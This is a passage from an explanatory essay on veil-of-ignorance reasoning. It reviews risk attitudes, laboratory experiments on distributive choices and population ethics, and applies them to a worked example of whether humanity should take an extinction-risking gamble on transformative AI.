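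This is a strong reply if the direct approach is reasonably effective. Pettigrew anticipates part of it by letting both charities spend some of their money on improving the future if there is one. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead as the improvement grows, but with an exponent of 2, the improvement has to be very large. So a party that cautious could still favour extinction if she thought tyranny was very hard to prevent.

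Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They think the climber should turn back because she should not expose her friends to a serious danger they have not agreed to. This would explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has consented, even if she does not know how cautious he generally is. It also gives a simpler reason for hesitating over the AI gamble, since most people have not agreed to it.

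Mogensen finds a further problem in combining many people's attitudes to risk. Afryea and Beom-seok each have 5 units of well-being. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function x², so each values the flip at 2.75 and would refuse it. But the flip is certain to raise their total from 10 to 11. Pettigrew adds up people's well-being in each outcome before applying the risk function, so on his approach we should flip the coin against the wishes of both. He accepts that his approach can override unanimous preferences and attributes this to differences in people's attitudes to risk, but the conflict arises here even though Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude.

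Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes requires first working out what the gamble is worth to each person, then combining the results. In the standard gamble the order makes no difference, because everyone lives or dies together. But it does matter when the choice affects who will exist, and he knows of no acceptable way to combine attitudes person by person in such cases.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difficulty with a woman deciding when to have a child. If she has one in her turbulent twenties, the child is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up cautious. If she waits until her thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other. A party who wanted to be careful on behalf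 of future people would therefore need a standard of caution that did not depend on which of them came to exist. Buchak's default could provide one, but she would have to defend it without appealing to what those people would choose.

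## What do people choose when experimenters put them behind a veil?

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but neither tested this on actual people. Experimenters began to do so in the 1980s. They can't make a volunteer forget her sex, her talents or her religion, so they hide something smaller, such as which of several incomes she will receive at the end of the session.

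### A high average with a guaranteed minimum

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions: that people behind a veil would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports a larger series of experiments with students at three North American universities and one in Warsaw. The students met in groups of five, read about four rules for distributing income and had to pass a test on them. In most versions, each student then practised alone on problems like this one, earning $1 for every $10,000 of the income she drew.

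| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income | $28,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Average income | $20,000 | $23,500 | $26,000 | $19,000 |
| Lowest income | $12,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |

A student who wants the highest minimum income, as Rawls recommended, should choose set 4, while one who wants the highest average, as Harsanyi recommended, should choose set 3. A third student might want the highest average among the sets that guarantee everyone some minimum, which is set 2 if she puts the minimum at $10,000. The remaining rule limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

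Each group then discussed the rules for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. In most versions, the experimenters applied the group's rule to sets of incomes the students had not seen and gave each student a random place in the resulting income distribution.

Of the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 63 chose a high average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average, seven chose to limit the income gap, and one chose the highest minimum. Seven other groups failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut the discussion to five minutes. In North America the guaranteed minimum averaged about $11,000, a little above the $10,000 that the experimenters treated as the poverty line. Many students wanted to protect people from destitution without removing the incentive to work. One did not want "to see people starve to death", but also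 objected to anyone limiting what a person could earn.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar position in 1973. People insure their houses because losing a home with no money to buy another would be a calamity, but they don't conclude that they should make their worst outcome as good as possible no matter what they give up.

These results are awkward for Rawls, who had considered and rejected this compromise. The students had no probabilities for the incomes they might face, which is one of his conditions for using maximin, but they still avoided maximin. The experimenters also tried to draw attention to bad outcomes. Some groups practised on sets with much lower minimums, and some received $40 each and had to choose a rule for distributing losses from that money. Of the 30 groups that faced one or both of these changes, none chose the highest minimum, and seven chose the highest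 average.

Rawls could fairly reply that none of the students risked anything intolerable. He also came to think that maximin gives strong support only to equal basic liberties, and no student's liberty was at stake.

### Which lives to save

Experiments about saving lives seem to favour Harsanyi. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used several moral dilemmas, including one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, so that pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, and said what they would want for themselves. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and approved of pushing more often than participants who had skipped the exercise. The exercise had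 similar effects on judgements about a medical dilemma and self-driving cars, and on whether participants gave real money to a more or a less effective charity.

Looking at a problem from both sides may explain part of the veil's effect, but not all of it. The review *Moral Decision Making* describes research in which people who saw a car crash from the viewpoints of both the passenger and a pedestrian also preferred to save more lives. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) recounts an earlier experiment in which 735 people considered a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Some participants imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, and so a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Others imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. Everyone had to consider both positions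 and do similar arithmetic, but the first group was more likely to approve of saving the nine.

The 2021 paper concerns a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. In the larger of two studies, with 1,256 participants after exclusions, 53 per cent of those who had not done the veil exercise thought the doctor could give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 61 per cent of those who had first imagined having an even chance of being either patient.

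| Age of participant | Approved of saving the younger patient without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise seems to have removed older people's self-interest, but only 37 participants over 60 did it and passed the comprehension check. When the researchers included everyone, the figure for older participants was 55 per cent.

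People's own ages still affected what they wanted when they imagined themselves behind the veil. When asked which patient they would want the doctor to save for their own sake, 83 per cent of the youngest group chose the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of the oldest. Their ages should not have mattered if they had really thought of themselves as equally likely to be either patient, so people can follow the instructions for a veil and still be influenced by their own circumstances.

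*Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* argues that these findings support consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge actions by their results. But the findings don't support expected utility over maximin, because the two rules hardly differ in these cases. On the footbridge someone dies either way, so maximin is indifferent, and leximin favours pushing because more people survive. With the ventilator, if the older patient gets it, a person behind the veil will die at either 25 or 80. If the younger patient gets it, she will die at either 65 or 80. Maximin therefore also favours saving the younger patient, if she compares whole lifetimes. The experiments are better evidence that people behind a veil care less about who arrived first, or about the wrong of pushing someone, than that they reject maximin.

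### An AI assistant that helps the worst off

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested the two rules against each other in five online studies with 2,508 people in total. Each participant joined a group of four harvesting trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from very poor to very rich. An AI assistant could either help those with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Some participants chose the assistant's rule before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

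Participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst off in four of the five studies. In the largest study of the basic game, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times those of participants who knew their fields. If 50 per cent of participants who knew their fields helped the worst off, an effect of that size would mean that about 72 per cent did so behind the veil. In the other three of these four studies, the odds were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high, but the highest figure came from a small study and is very imprecise.

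The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked whether she would choose the same rule again. In the same large study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off stood by that rule when it would take away their advantage, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their fields. This partly supports Rawls's hope that people would keep to what they had agreed, but the new round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to the rule.

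### Caution or fairness?

Someone behind a veil may help the worst off because she thinks it fair, or because she is afraid of being one of them. Her choice alone doesn't reveal which, because she could turn out to be anyone. As *Biases in choices about fairness* notes, if 2 per cent of the people in a society are in poverty, she also has a 2 per cent chance of being poor.

If people help the worst off out of fairness, their choices are little evidence of how they would view the AI gamble, because everyone would live or die together and nobody would end up worse off than anyone else. Their choices are better evidence that they would want to avoid a shared catastrophe if they are acting out of caution.

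The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch compared choices made behind a veil, which affected other people, with choices that affected only the chooser. According to Weidinger and colleagues, her participants gave the worst off more priority when other people were involved, a difference that fear for their own payments would not explain.

Weidinger and colleagues also found more evidence of fairness than of caution. Participants explained their choices, and raters who did not know each person's condition noted any mention of fairness or equality. In the first study, these mentions accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by the researchers' measure, while a questionnaire about attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent.

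This comparison probably exaggerates the importance of fairness. Participants explained their choices afterward, and "it was fair" is a natural explanation for helping the disadvantaged, whatever the real motive. A general questionnaire about risk may also be a poor predictor of how someone will behave in a game about trees. In the fourth study, the veil made participants more likely to help the worst off even though the researchers had told them that the other harvesters were computer programs. People don't seem to owe computer programs anything, so some of these participants may have been protecting their own bonuses.

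The fifth study is better evidence for fairness. It replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and showed only bar charts of the harvests. The veil had no clear effect. People who were merely cautious could still have used the charts to avoid a small harvest, so the descriptions seem to have mattered, perhaps because they made people think about disadvantage. But with only 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

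### Why the results differ

| | What people could gain or lose | What they knew about their chances | What they could choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Small cash payments | A random place among incomes they had not seen | Four rules, or one of their own |
| Huang and colleagues, ventilator study | Imagined years of life | An even chance of being either patient | Which of two patients to save |
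| Weidinger and colleagues | A bonus of up to £1.50 | A random place among four fields | Two rules |

Much of the apparent conflict between the two experiments comes from the different options they offered. The students could protect the poor and still aim for a high average, and most did. The harvesters had no such compromise, so a person who wanted a decent minimum and then as many trees as possible would have had to choose between those aims, and might well have put the minimum first. The same person could have been a satisfied member of one of the 63 groups in the income experiment and supported the worst off in the harvesting one. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing compromises of this kind.

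A choice behind the veil also depends on what is at stake, as Chung notes. People can divide money in many ways, but two patients can't share one ventilator. Stating the odds may itself affect the choice, since telling someone she has five chances in six of living does most of an expected-utility calculation for her. None of these experiments varied the odds, the stakes and the options separately, so they do not show how much each contributed.

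### From small bonuses to extinction

The most popular rule in the income experiments is ambiguous when applied to the AI gamble. Suppose a group wants to guarantee everyone at least 20 more years of life, and then maximize the average. Forgoing the technology gives everyone 40 years, while the gamble gives everyone 60 or none. If the guarantee applies to the years people actually get, any risk of extinction violates it, and the group must refuse the gamble, as under maximin. If it applies only to expected years, the gamble satisfies it up to a risk of two thirds. The group would then compare averages and accept any risk below one third, as under expected utility. The students never had to say which guarantee they meant, because every set of incomes had a definite minimum.

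The stakes were also tiny. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that their results survived some changes in the stakes, but someone who is relaxed about risking $40 may be terrified of risking her life. All the experiments involved a fixed group of people, and none included a disaster that would kill everyone. Even in the life-saving dilemmas, somebody always survived. Researchers could cheaply test part of what is missing by asking groups of five to choose between one member, picked at random, certainly losing her payment and a one-in-five chance of all five losing theirs. That would show whether people treat a shared loss differently when each person's risk is the same, but not how they would feel about the end of humanity.

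Even a perfect experiment would show only what people choose. An impartial majority might still choose the wrong rule, for example because they misunderstand probability. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can inform the answer to a moral question but cannot settle it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer go further and think that broad agreement under impartial conditions has some moral authority of its own. In support, they report that students' backgrounds explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in their initial support for a guaranteed minimum. But university students are a narrow sample of the people an extinction gamble would affect.

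Their more modest argument, which is harder to reject, is that one person may be unable to imagine other people's values well enough to work out what a varied group would agree on. Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to do this alone and reached opposite answers. So when a philosopher says that anyone behind the veil would choose a certain rule, it is reasonable to test that claim on real people. If only one group in 81 chooses the rule, she can still defend it, but she has to explain what the other 80 misunderstood or how their situation differed.

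In the ventilator study, saving the younger patient gave participants a better prospect whether they compared years remaining or whole lifetimes, yet nearly a quarter of those who passed the comprehension check did not want the younger patient saved. We should expect much more disagreement about a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and Harsanyi's observer would have to allow for it.

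## Can people who may never exist be placed behind the veil?

The volunteers in these experiments would exist whichever rule they chose, but the AI gamble affects who will ever be born. If everyone dies, a woman who would have been born in 2150 will never live. This is different from dying young or growing up poor, and it is unclear whether it is a loss to her.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), Derek Parfit imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. A party behind the veil who assumes that she will exist would welcome this discovery, since she would get a thousand years and the only drawback would be childlessness. Parfit thought that ending history this way would probably be very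 much worse than carrying on, given what later people could achieve. The party never weighs that view, because by assuming that she will exist she has already left out the unborn.

Deciding whom to put behind the veil is therefore part of the moral question. There are three obvious candidates.

| Who is behind the veil | What a party knows about her own existence | What she could lose if humanity ends |
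|---|---|---|
| One generation, such as the people alive now | She is alive when the choice takes effect | The rest of her life, and her hopes for her descendants |
| Everyone who will ever live | She lives at some time, but does not know when | The rest of her life, if she is alive when it happens |
| Everyone who could live | She may never live | Perhaps also her chance of living at all |

In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) considers a similar list of who might be behind the veil. She concludes that no option on it produces acceptable principles for future people without contradicting itself or the rest of Rawls's theory.

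### Rawls's single generation

The parties behind Rawls's veil know that they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Among other things, they choose a rule for how much each generation should save for the next, which Rawls called the just savings principle. Early generations must build up enough wealth to support just institutions and secure basic liberties. Once these are secure, people may stop adding to that wealth, even if further saving would make their descendants much richer.

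Rawls found it hard to explain why a self-interested generation would save anything, since earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties choose can change that. In 1971 he assumed that the parties were heads of families who care about their children and grandchildren. Finneron-Burns objects that this is arbitrary, since Rawls does not let the parties care about one another. She adds that their concern for descendants may not extend far enough, because a policy can do no harm for several generations and then do a great deal, as with a risk of extinction that will not arise for two hundred years. Rawls later dropped the assumption about families and asked instead which principle the members of any generation would want earlier generations to have followed.

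Neither version clearly forbids people from ending the series of generations. A duty to save requires each generation to leave enough for its successors, and a generation without successors has nobody to provide for. Similarly, parents who must leave each child a tenth of their wealth would not break that rule by having no children. Rawls also thought that each generation should help to preserve just institutions, which cannot outlast the people who live under them. But the institutions are preserved to benefit those people, so this duty gives little reason to make sure that there are any. Finneron-Burns suggests that extinction might be bad without being unjust, because there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. This is plausible if people simply stop having children, but a gamble that killed eight billion people could still be unjust to them.

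Rawls's later test favours gambling with extinction, because people judge their ancestors' choices in hindsight, and no one is left to judge a gamble that ended in extinction. The test looks stricter because no party would want her ancestors to have ended the human race, but she already knows that they did not. Suppose they ran a one-in-ten risk of extinction to obtain a great advance in medicine. Since she is alive, she knows that the gamble succeeded, and she has the medicine.

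The philosopher Johan Gustafsson raised a further problem, which Mogensen discusses in *The good news about just saving*. Suppose the parties can choose a principle under which every generation consumes everything and has no children. If they choose it, only one generation will ever exist, so they can infer that they belong to it and will have everything to themselves. Self-interest then favours ending the series of generations with the first.

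Mogensen answers that the parties should treat their choice as evidence about the world they live in, not as something that changes it. This is evidential decision theory, under which a person picks the option she would be most pleased to learn she had picked. If a party learned that everyone follows the consume-everything principle, she would know that she belonged to the first generation, which is poor. If she learned that every generation saves, she might well belong to a later and richer one. She would prefer the second news, so she chooses to save.

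This favors continuing the series only because later generations are better off. If soil and fuel were running out, and each generation was going to be a little poorer than the last but still glad to be alive, Mogensen's party would rather learn that there was only one generation. She wants humanity to continue because she hopes to be one of its richer members, and she sees no loss in the absence of people who would otherwise have been born.

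### Everyone who will ever live

In the 1970s the philosopher Jane English suggested that Rawls could solve the problem of saving by including people from every generation behind the veil. A party who might live in any century has reason to want earlier people to save, and to fear policies whose harms come late. Rawls thought that imagining such an assembly "would stretch fantasy too far". Mogensen suggests a better reason for doubt, which is that the assembly's decisions will affect who ever lives, so nobody can determine its members before it decides.

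The list would change even if the number of people stayed the same. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if your parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had someone else. So small changes in people's lives lead to different children, who grow up and have different children of their own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts, Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Transformative AI would probably affect who meets whom, and when they have children, at least as much as railways did. After enough generations, a world that took the gamble and won would share no inhabitants with a world that declined it.

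On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Parfit's example of a woman called Clare is awkward for this view. If Clare conceives a child now, a disease will kill the child at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. The first child's life would be well worth living, and that child's only alternative is never to exist. So Clare makes nobody worse off by refusing to wait, yet most people think she should wait. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why.

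Some philosophers accept that Clare does nothing wrong, and others think she has a reason to wait, but a weaker one than if a single child's health were at stake. Parfit thought her reason was just as strong. If he was right, a party has to consider how well things would go for possible people, meaning those who will exist on some of the available choices but not others. An assembly of those who will in fact live leaves out the child Clare could have had instead.

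In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin (2023) argues against placing people who may never exist behind the veil. He considers a family deciding whether to have another child. If the child is born, she should count equally with everyone else, but Quiggin thinks it nonsensical to give weight to a child who does not exist. Similarly, people behind the veil are choosing a society to which they will belong, and he sees no way to include the infinite set of people who will never be born. He would still count future people who will exist under a given choice. In his view, the best society is the one whose members have the highest average well-being.

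Quiggin's view is more attractive on how many children to have than on extinction. Few people think that a couple with three children has wronged a fourth child they never had, and his main target is governments that would press families to have more children than they want. He allows that people might one day need encouragement to have children, because a population below perhaps 100 million could not sustain a modern civilisation. This is a reason to avoid a shrinking population in which life is getting worse, but it does not apply to Parfit's last generation, who live well for a thousand years and then die out.

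*The non-identity problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, uses another case to test whether populations should be judged by their average well-being. A disease makes everyone in the world sterile, and Norway, which has the highest quality of life, can make only enough antidote for its own people. The next generation is entirely Norwegian, slightly poorer than their parents but better off than the average person was before the disease. Average well-being has therefore risen. The notes suggest that people may still resist calling this an improvement because so much of the variety of human life would be lost. They offer a fairer test in which the world's population stopped growing 200 years ago, but life today is as varied and technology as advanced as in the actual world, and everyone is somewhat better off. Many people would call that an improvement, so it is not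 always absurd to prefer a smaller population with a higher average.

### Parfit's objection

Because a principle about population affects how many people exist, Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that a party behind the veil breaks its rules if she assumes that she will exist whatever principle she chooses. He compares her to someone who chooses a principle that disadvantages women while assuming that he is a man.

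One might reply that the two cases are different. A woman who lives under unfair laws suffers from them, while a person who never exists does not suffer from anything. Parfit anticipated that some people would go on assuming that the parties exist, and offered them two versions of the last generation in history:

- In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years.
- In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally severe agony for fifty years minus a day.

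A party who is certain to be in whichever hell comes about should prefer Hell Two, because she will suffer for one day less. But Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering, and it is very hard to believe that Hell Two is better. The example shows that a party who is sure of existing can ignore something that clearly matters. Someone could still agree that Hell Two is worse and deny that anything is lost when people who would have had good lives never exist.

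Parfit also rejected the natural remedy, which is to let the parties wonder whether they will ever exist. He argued that although we can imagine a different history in which we were never born, we cannot suppose that we never exist in actual history, since someone has to do the supposing. He concluded that the veil is the wrong method for deciding how many people there should be, much as Rawls had conceded that it was the wrong method for deciding how to treat animals.

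### Admitting people who could live

*Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) describes a 1975 proposal by the philosopher Gregory Kavka to include possible people behind the veil. Under this proposal, each party has an equal chance of being anyone who would exist under at least one of the options, and never existing counts as zero.

Suppose a couple can have two children, whose lives would each be worth 50, or the same two and a third, in which case each life would be worth 40. A party who is sure of being one of their children prefers the smaller family. Kavka's party has a one-in-three chance of being each of the three possible children. The smaller family gives her a two-in-three chance of existing, so it is worth 2/3 × 50, or about 33, to her, while the larger one is worth 40. Because she may never exist, she ranks the families by total welfare instead of average welfare.

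This also partly answers Quiggin's complaint about an infinite set of people. Only people who would exist under at least one available option need to be included. If Kavka added a thousand people who would exist under neither option, both figures would shrink in the same proportion, and the larger family would still rank higher.

Kavka suggested that a party who cannot doubt her own existence could choose on behalf of a client who may or may not exist. People already make choices of this kind. Thomas imagines a woman very early in pregnancy who can take a vitamin. If she takes it, there is a 95 per cent chance that a child, Jill, will exist and be very happy. If she doesn't, there is a 95.01 per cent chance that Jill will exist, but Jill's life will be mediocre. Many people think it obvious that the woman should take the vitamin for Jill's sake, even though Jill may never exist. So Parfit's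 point about what we can suppose of ourselves does not rule out choosing for possible people.

The idea of a trustee fits Rawls's later work quite well, since there he called the parties representatives of citizens. Mogensen regrets this change because, he argues, if guardians choose for the citizens, the original position does less well at representing citizens as free people making an agreement among themselves.

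Other philosophers counted possible people without putting them in an assembly. In 1975, R. M. Hare appealed to a version of the golden rule that says we should do for others what we are glad others did for us. Most of us are glad our parents had us, and Hare thought this gives us some reason to bring other people into existence. In 1978, L. W. Sumner defended classical utilitarianism about population, the view that happiness in a new life counts as much as the same amount of happiness in an existing one.

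### Is anyone deprived?

A common objection to all these proposals is that nobody is deprived by not being born. David Heyd argued in *Genethics* (1992) that we can judge decisions about creating people only by how they affect actual people, because nobody else has interests to consider. According to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), Jan Narveson seems to hold a related view, that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person. McMahan calls this the requirement of a complainant. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would have been born in the next century never exist, so they cannot be complainants.

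The requirement explains why many people think it wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly, but not wrong to decline to have a happy one, since only the suffering child would exist to complain. But as McMahan points out, it can't explain why someone in Clare's position should wait, because a child she had now would have no complaint.

The philosopher John Broome objects to the claim that existing is better for a person than never existing. He argues that if existing were better for her, never existing would have been worse for her, but if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. Thomas compares this view to the thought that the number two is neither redder nor less red than the sun, because numbers don't have any degree of redness.

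Parfit came to accept most of this but still thought that possible people matter. He imagined that Sam could either live through fifty years of suffering or never exist. That life would clearly be bad for Sam, although if he had never existed, there would have been no Sam to benefit. A life can therefore be bad for someone without being worse for him than never existing, and Parfit argued that a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. He allowed that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but thought the difference could only be one of degree.

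Broome also thinks that an extra person can make the world better, although he denies that existing is better for her. He rejects the appealing idea that adding a person is neutral, meaning that it leaves the world exactly as good as it would be without her. If this were true both when her life would be good and when it would be very good, then adding her with a good life would be exactly as good as adding her with a very good one, which is plainly false. A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without her are incomparable rather than equally good. This avoids the contradiction but makes it hard to say anything about choices that change the size of the population.

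If Broome is right, extinction could be a great loss without being a loss to the people who are never born. A party who asks only what is good for her would then overlook this loss, however carefully she imagined possible people's lives.

### A veil without a chooser

Thomas avoids several of these difficulties by removing the party altogether. On his version, one distribution of well-being is at least as good as another if equal chances of the lives in the first would be at least as good for an individual as equal chances of the lives in the second. He derives this from three simpler principles. Suppose that x and y are two levels of lifetime well-being, and compare three ways of giving them to Ann and Bob:

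| | If a coin lands heads | If it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places | Ann gets x, Bob gets y | Ann gets x, Bob gets y |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets x, Bob gets y | Ann gets y, Bob gets x |
| Shared luck | Both get x | Both get y |

It doesn't matter which of them has which life, so fixed places are as good as opposite luck. As with the coin tosses for fruit, opposite and shared luck give each person the same prospects, so those two are also equally good. Under shared luck, Ann and Bob are always in the same position, so whatever is better for each of them is better overall. So a world in which Ann has x and Bob has y is as good as shared luck, and we can judge it by asking how good an even chance of x or y would be for one person, which is what Harsanyi's observer would ask.

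Each step has opponents. Diamond, who wanted to give weight to fair chances, might prefer opposite luck to fixed places. Egalitarians may prefer shared luck to opposite luck, because neither Ann nor Bob ends up worse off than the other. Prioritarians may want more caution on Ann's and Bob's behalf than their own good requires. Thomas gives similar replies to all three. For example, if opposite luck were better than fixed places, it should still be better if Ann and Bob each got slightly less under it. We would then be recommending a plan whose every outcome was worse than that of fixed places, if we ignore who got which life. Someone who cares enough about fairness might accept this, but it counts against preferring opposite luck.

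The argument follows Harsanyi rather than Rawls in giving each life an equal chance. It does not assume expected utility, so a cautious rule like Buchak's could still determine how good an even chance of x or y is. Maximin could too, though Thomas finds it completely implausible when probabilities are available.

The veil can also cover people who may never exist. Suppose Ann's life is worth 10 and Bob is never born. To judge this world from behind the veil, we have to ask how good it is for an individual to have an even chance of living a life worth 10 or never existing. Thomas calls this the risky existential question, and finds that what the veil implies about population depends on the answer.

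Besides the vitamin, he uses a case in which a couple has a frozen embryo that would grow into Jill, who would have a happy life. They can incubate it, or toss a coin to decide whether to incubate it. We can ask which option would be better for Jill.

| How a chance of never existing counts for a person | The vitamin | The embryo | What follows for populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a definite value, such as zero | Take it | Incubating is better for Jill | Add up well-being, perhaps counting only what each life contributes above or below some fixed level |
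| It makes no difference, and only how good her life would be if she lived matters | Take it | Neither is better for Jill | A form of the average rule |
| It makes her prospects impossible to compare with any that give a different chance of existing | No verdict | No verdict | No ranking unless the expected number of people is the same |

The last answer is natural for someone who thinks that existing and not existing cannot be compared. But it would make the veil almost useless for ranking the options here, because nearly any change in the risk of extinction changes the expected number of people.

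Thomas finds the middle answer the most intuitive. It ranks risky options by expected total well-being divided by the expected number of people, which avoids some of the strange results of simpler averages. But it still ranks Hell Two higher, because its inhabitants are each very slightly better off. In effect, it again assumes a party who is certain to exist, so anyone persuaded by Parfit's objection will probably reject it.

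Giving non-existence a definite value avoids this mistake about the hells. But if that value is zero, it leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a large population with wonderful lives. The equivalent for one person is that a guaranteed life barely worth living is better than a small enough chance of a blissful life and otherwise not existing. Some people will find that easier to accept, and others will think it just as bad.

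Someone who agrees with Broome that existing is never better for a person cannot give this last answer, but Thomas shows that this person can use nearly the same argument. Instead of asking what is better for Jill, she asks whether a world in which only Jill ever lives, and lives happily, would be better than an empty world. If she says yes, and applies expected utility to worlds with a single inhabitant, she too arrives at a rule that adds up well-being across everyone who could live. So to keep possible people from counting, one has to believe not only that nobody is deprived by not being born, but also, as Heyd did, that a world with one happy person is no better than an empty one.

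## What follows for the gamble when future people are counted?

People who agree on how dangerous transformative AI is and how much good it would do can still disagree about whether to take the gamble, because they count future people differently.

Suppose 8 billion people are alive now. If humanity forgoes the technology, another 72 billion will live after them before the species dies out, and all 80 billion will have lives worth 60, measured over the whole life rather than the years remaining. If humanity takes the gamble, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone now alive dies early, after a life worth 30, and that nobody is born afterwards. Otherwise, there are again 80 billion people, each with a life worth 66.

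| | Chance | People who live | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgoing | Certain | 80 billion | 60 | 4,800 billion |
| The gamble, if it ends in extinction | 10% | 8 billion | 30 | 240 billion |
| The gamble, if it succeeds | 90% | 80 billion | 66 | 5,280 billion |

### Three verdicts on one gamble

A party who is sure to exist, and who keeps the chances of extinction and success at 10 and 90 per cent, can expect a life worth

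0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 66 = 62.4.

This is better than 60, so she takes the gamble. If humanity goes extinct, she loses half the value of her own life, and the 72 billion people who would never live do not affect her calculation.

A party who may never live reaches the opposite verdict. Suppose she has an equal chance of being each of the 80 billion possible people, and that never existing counts as 0. If humanity goes extinct, she has only a one-in-ten chance of having lived, so that outcome is worth 3 to her instead of 30. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 66 = 59.7, and she narrowly declines it. Adding up everyone's welfare gives the same verdict, since the expected total is 4,776 billion with the gamble and 4,800 billion without it.

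Strictly, her list of possible people should be longer, because the 72 billion people born if the gamble succeeds would be different from the 72 billion born if humanity forgoes it. With all 152 billion on the list, both values fall, to about 31.4 for the gamble and about 31.6 for forgoing it, so she still declines.

There is also a second way to be sure of existing. A party could start with the 80 billion possible people and then rule out the cases in which she never lives. This rules out nine tenths of the cases in which humanity goes extinct and none of those in which the gamble succeeds. Her existence is therefore evidence of success, and the chance of extinction falls from 10 per cent to

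(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

When future people are counted, the person behind the veil can expect a life worth about 65.6, and she takes the gamble eagerly. Dividing the expected total of 4,776 billion by the expected 72.8 billion people gives the same figure.

The two calculations differ in what the party settles first. She gets 62.4 by supposing that one outcome or the other occurs and then giving herself a place in it, so she learns nothing from her existence about which outcome occurred. She gets 65.6 by asking who she might be before asking what happens, which gives more weight to outcomes with more people. A commenter in the online discussion *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* connects a similar disagreement to anthropics, the study of what people can infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random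 from the people who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked from all possible people, so your existence is evidence that many people exist.

The figure of 65.6 is high because most of the people it covers live only if the gamble succeeds. A party who reasons this way has an 11 per cent chance of being alive now, when she can expect 62.4, and an 89 per cent chance of living later, when her life is worth 66. But those who have to decide already know that they are alive now. They would be alive whether or not the technology was lethal, so their existence is no evidence that it is safe.

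| How the party counts people | Forgoing | The gamble | Risk cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is sure to exist, and the odds stay fixed | 60 | 62.4 | 17% |
| She is sure to exist, and outcomes with more people get more weight | 60 | 65.6 | 67% |
| She may never exist, which counts as 0 | 60 | 59.7 | 9.5% |

The cut-offs come from comparing the gain from success with the loss from extinction. In the second row, success gives 80 billion people 6 more units each, or 480 billion in all, while extinction takes 30 units from each of 8 billion people, or 240 billion. The gain is twice the loss, so the party accepts the gamble until extinction is twice as likely as success. In the third row, extinction also prevents 72 billion lives worth 60 units each, which raises the loss to 4,560 billion.

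Someone who thinks existing and never existing cannot be compared has no way to judge whether the gamble is worth taking, because it lowers the expected number of people from 80 billion to 72.8 billion.

### Maximin and the unborn

A party who follows maximin ignores the odds. If she looks only at lives that people actually live, the worst is 60 if humanity forgoes the gamble and 30 if it takes it, so she declines the gamble however small the risk.

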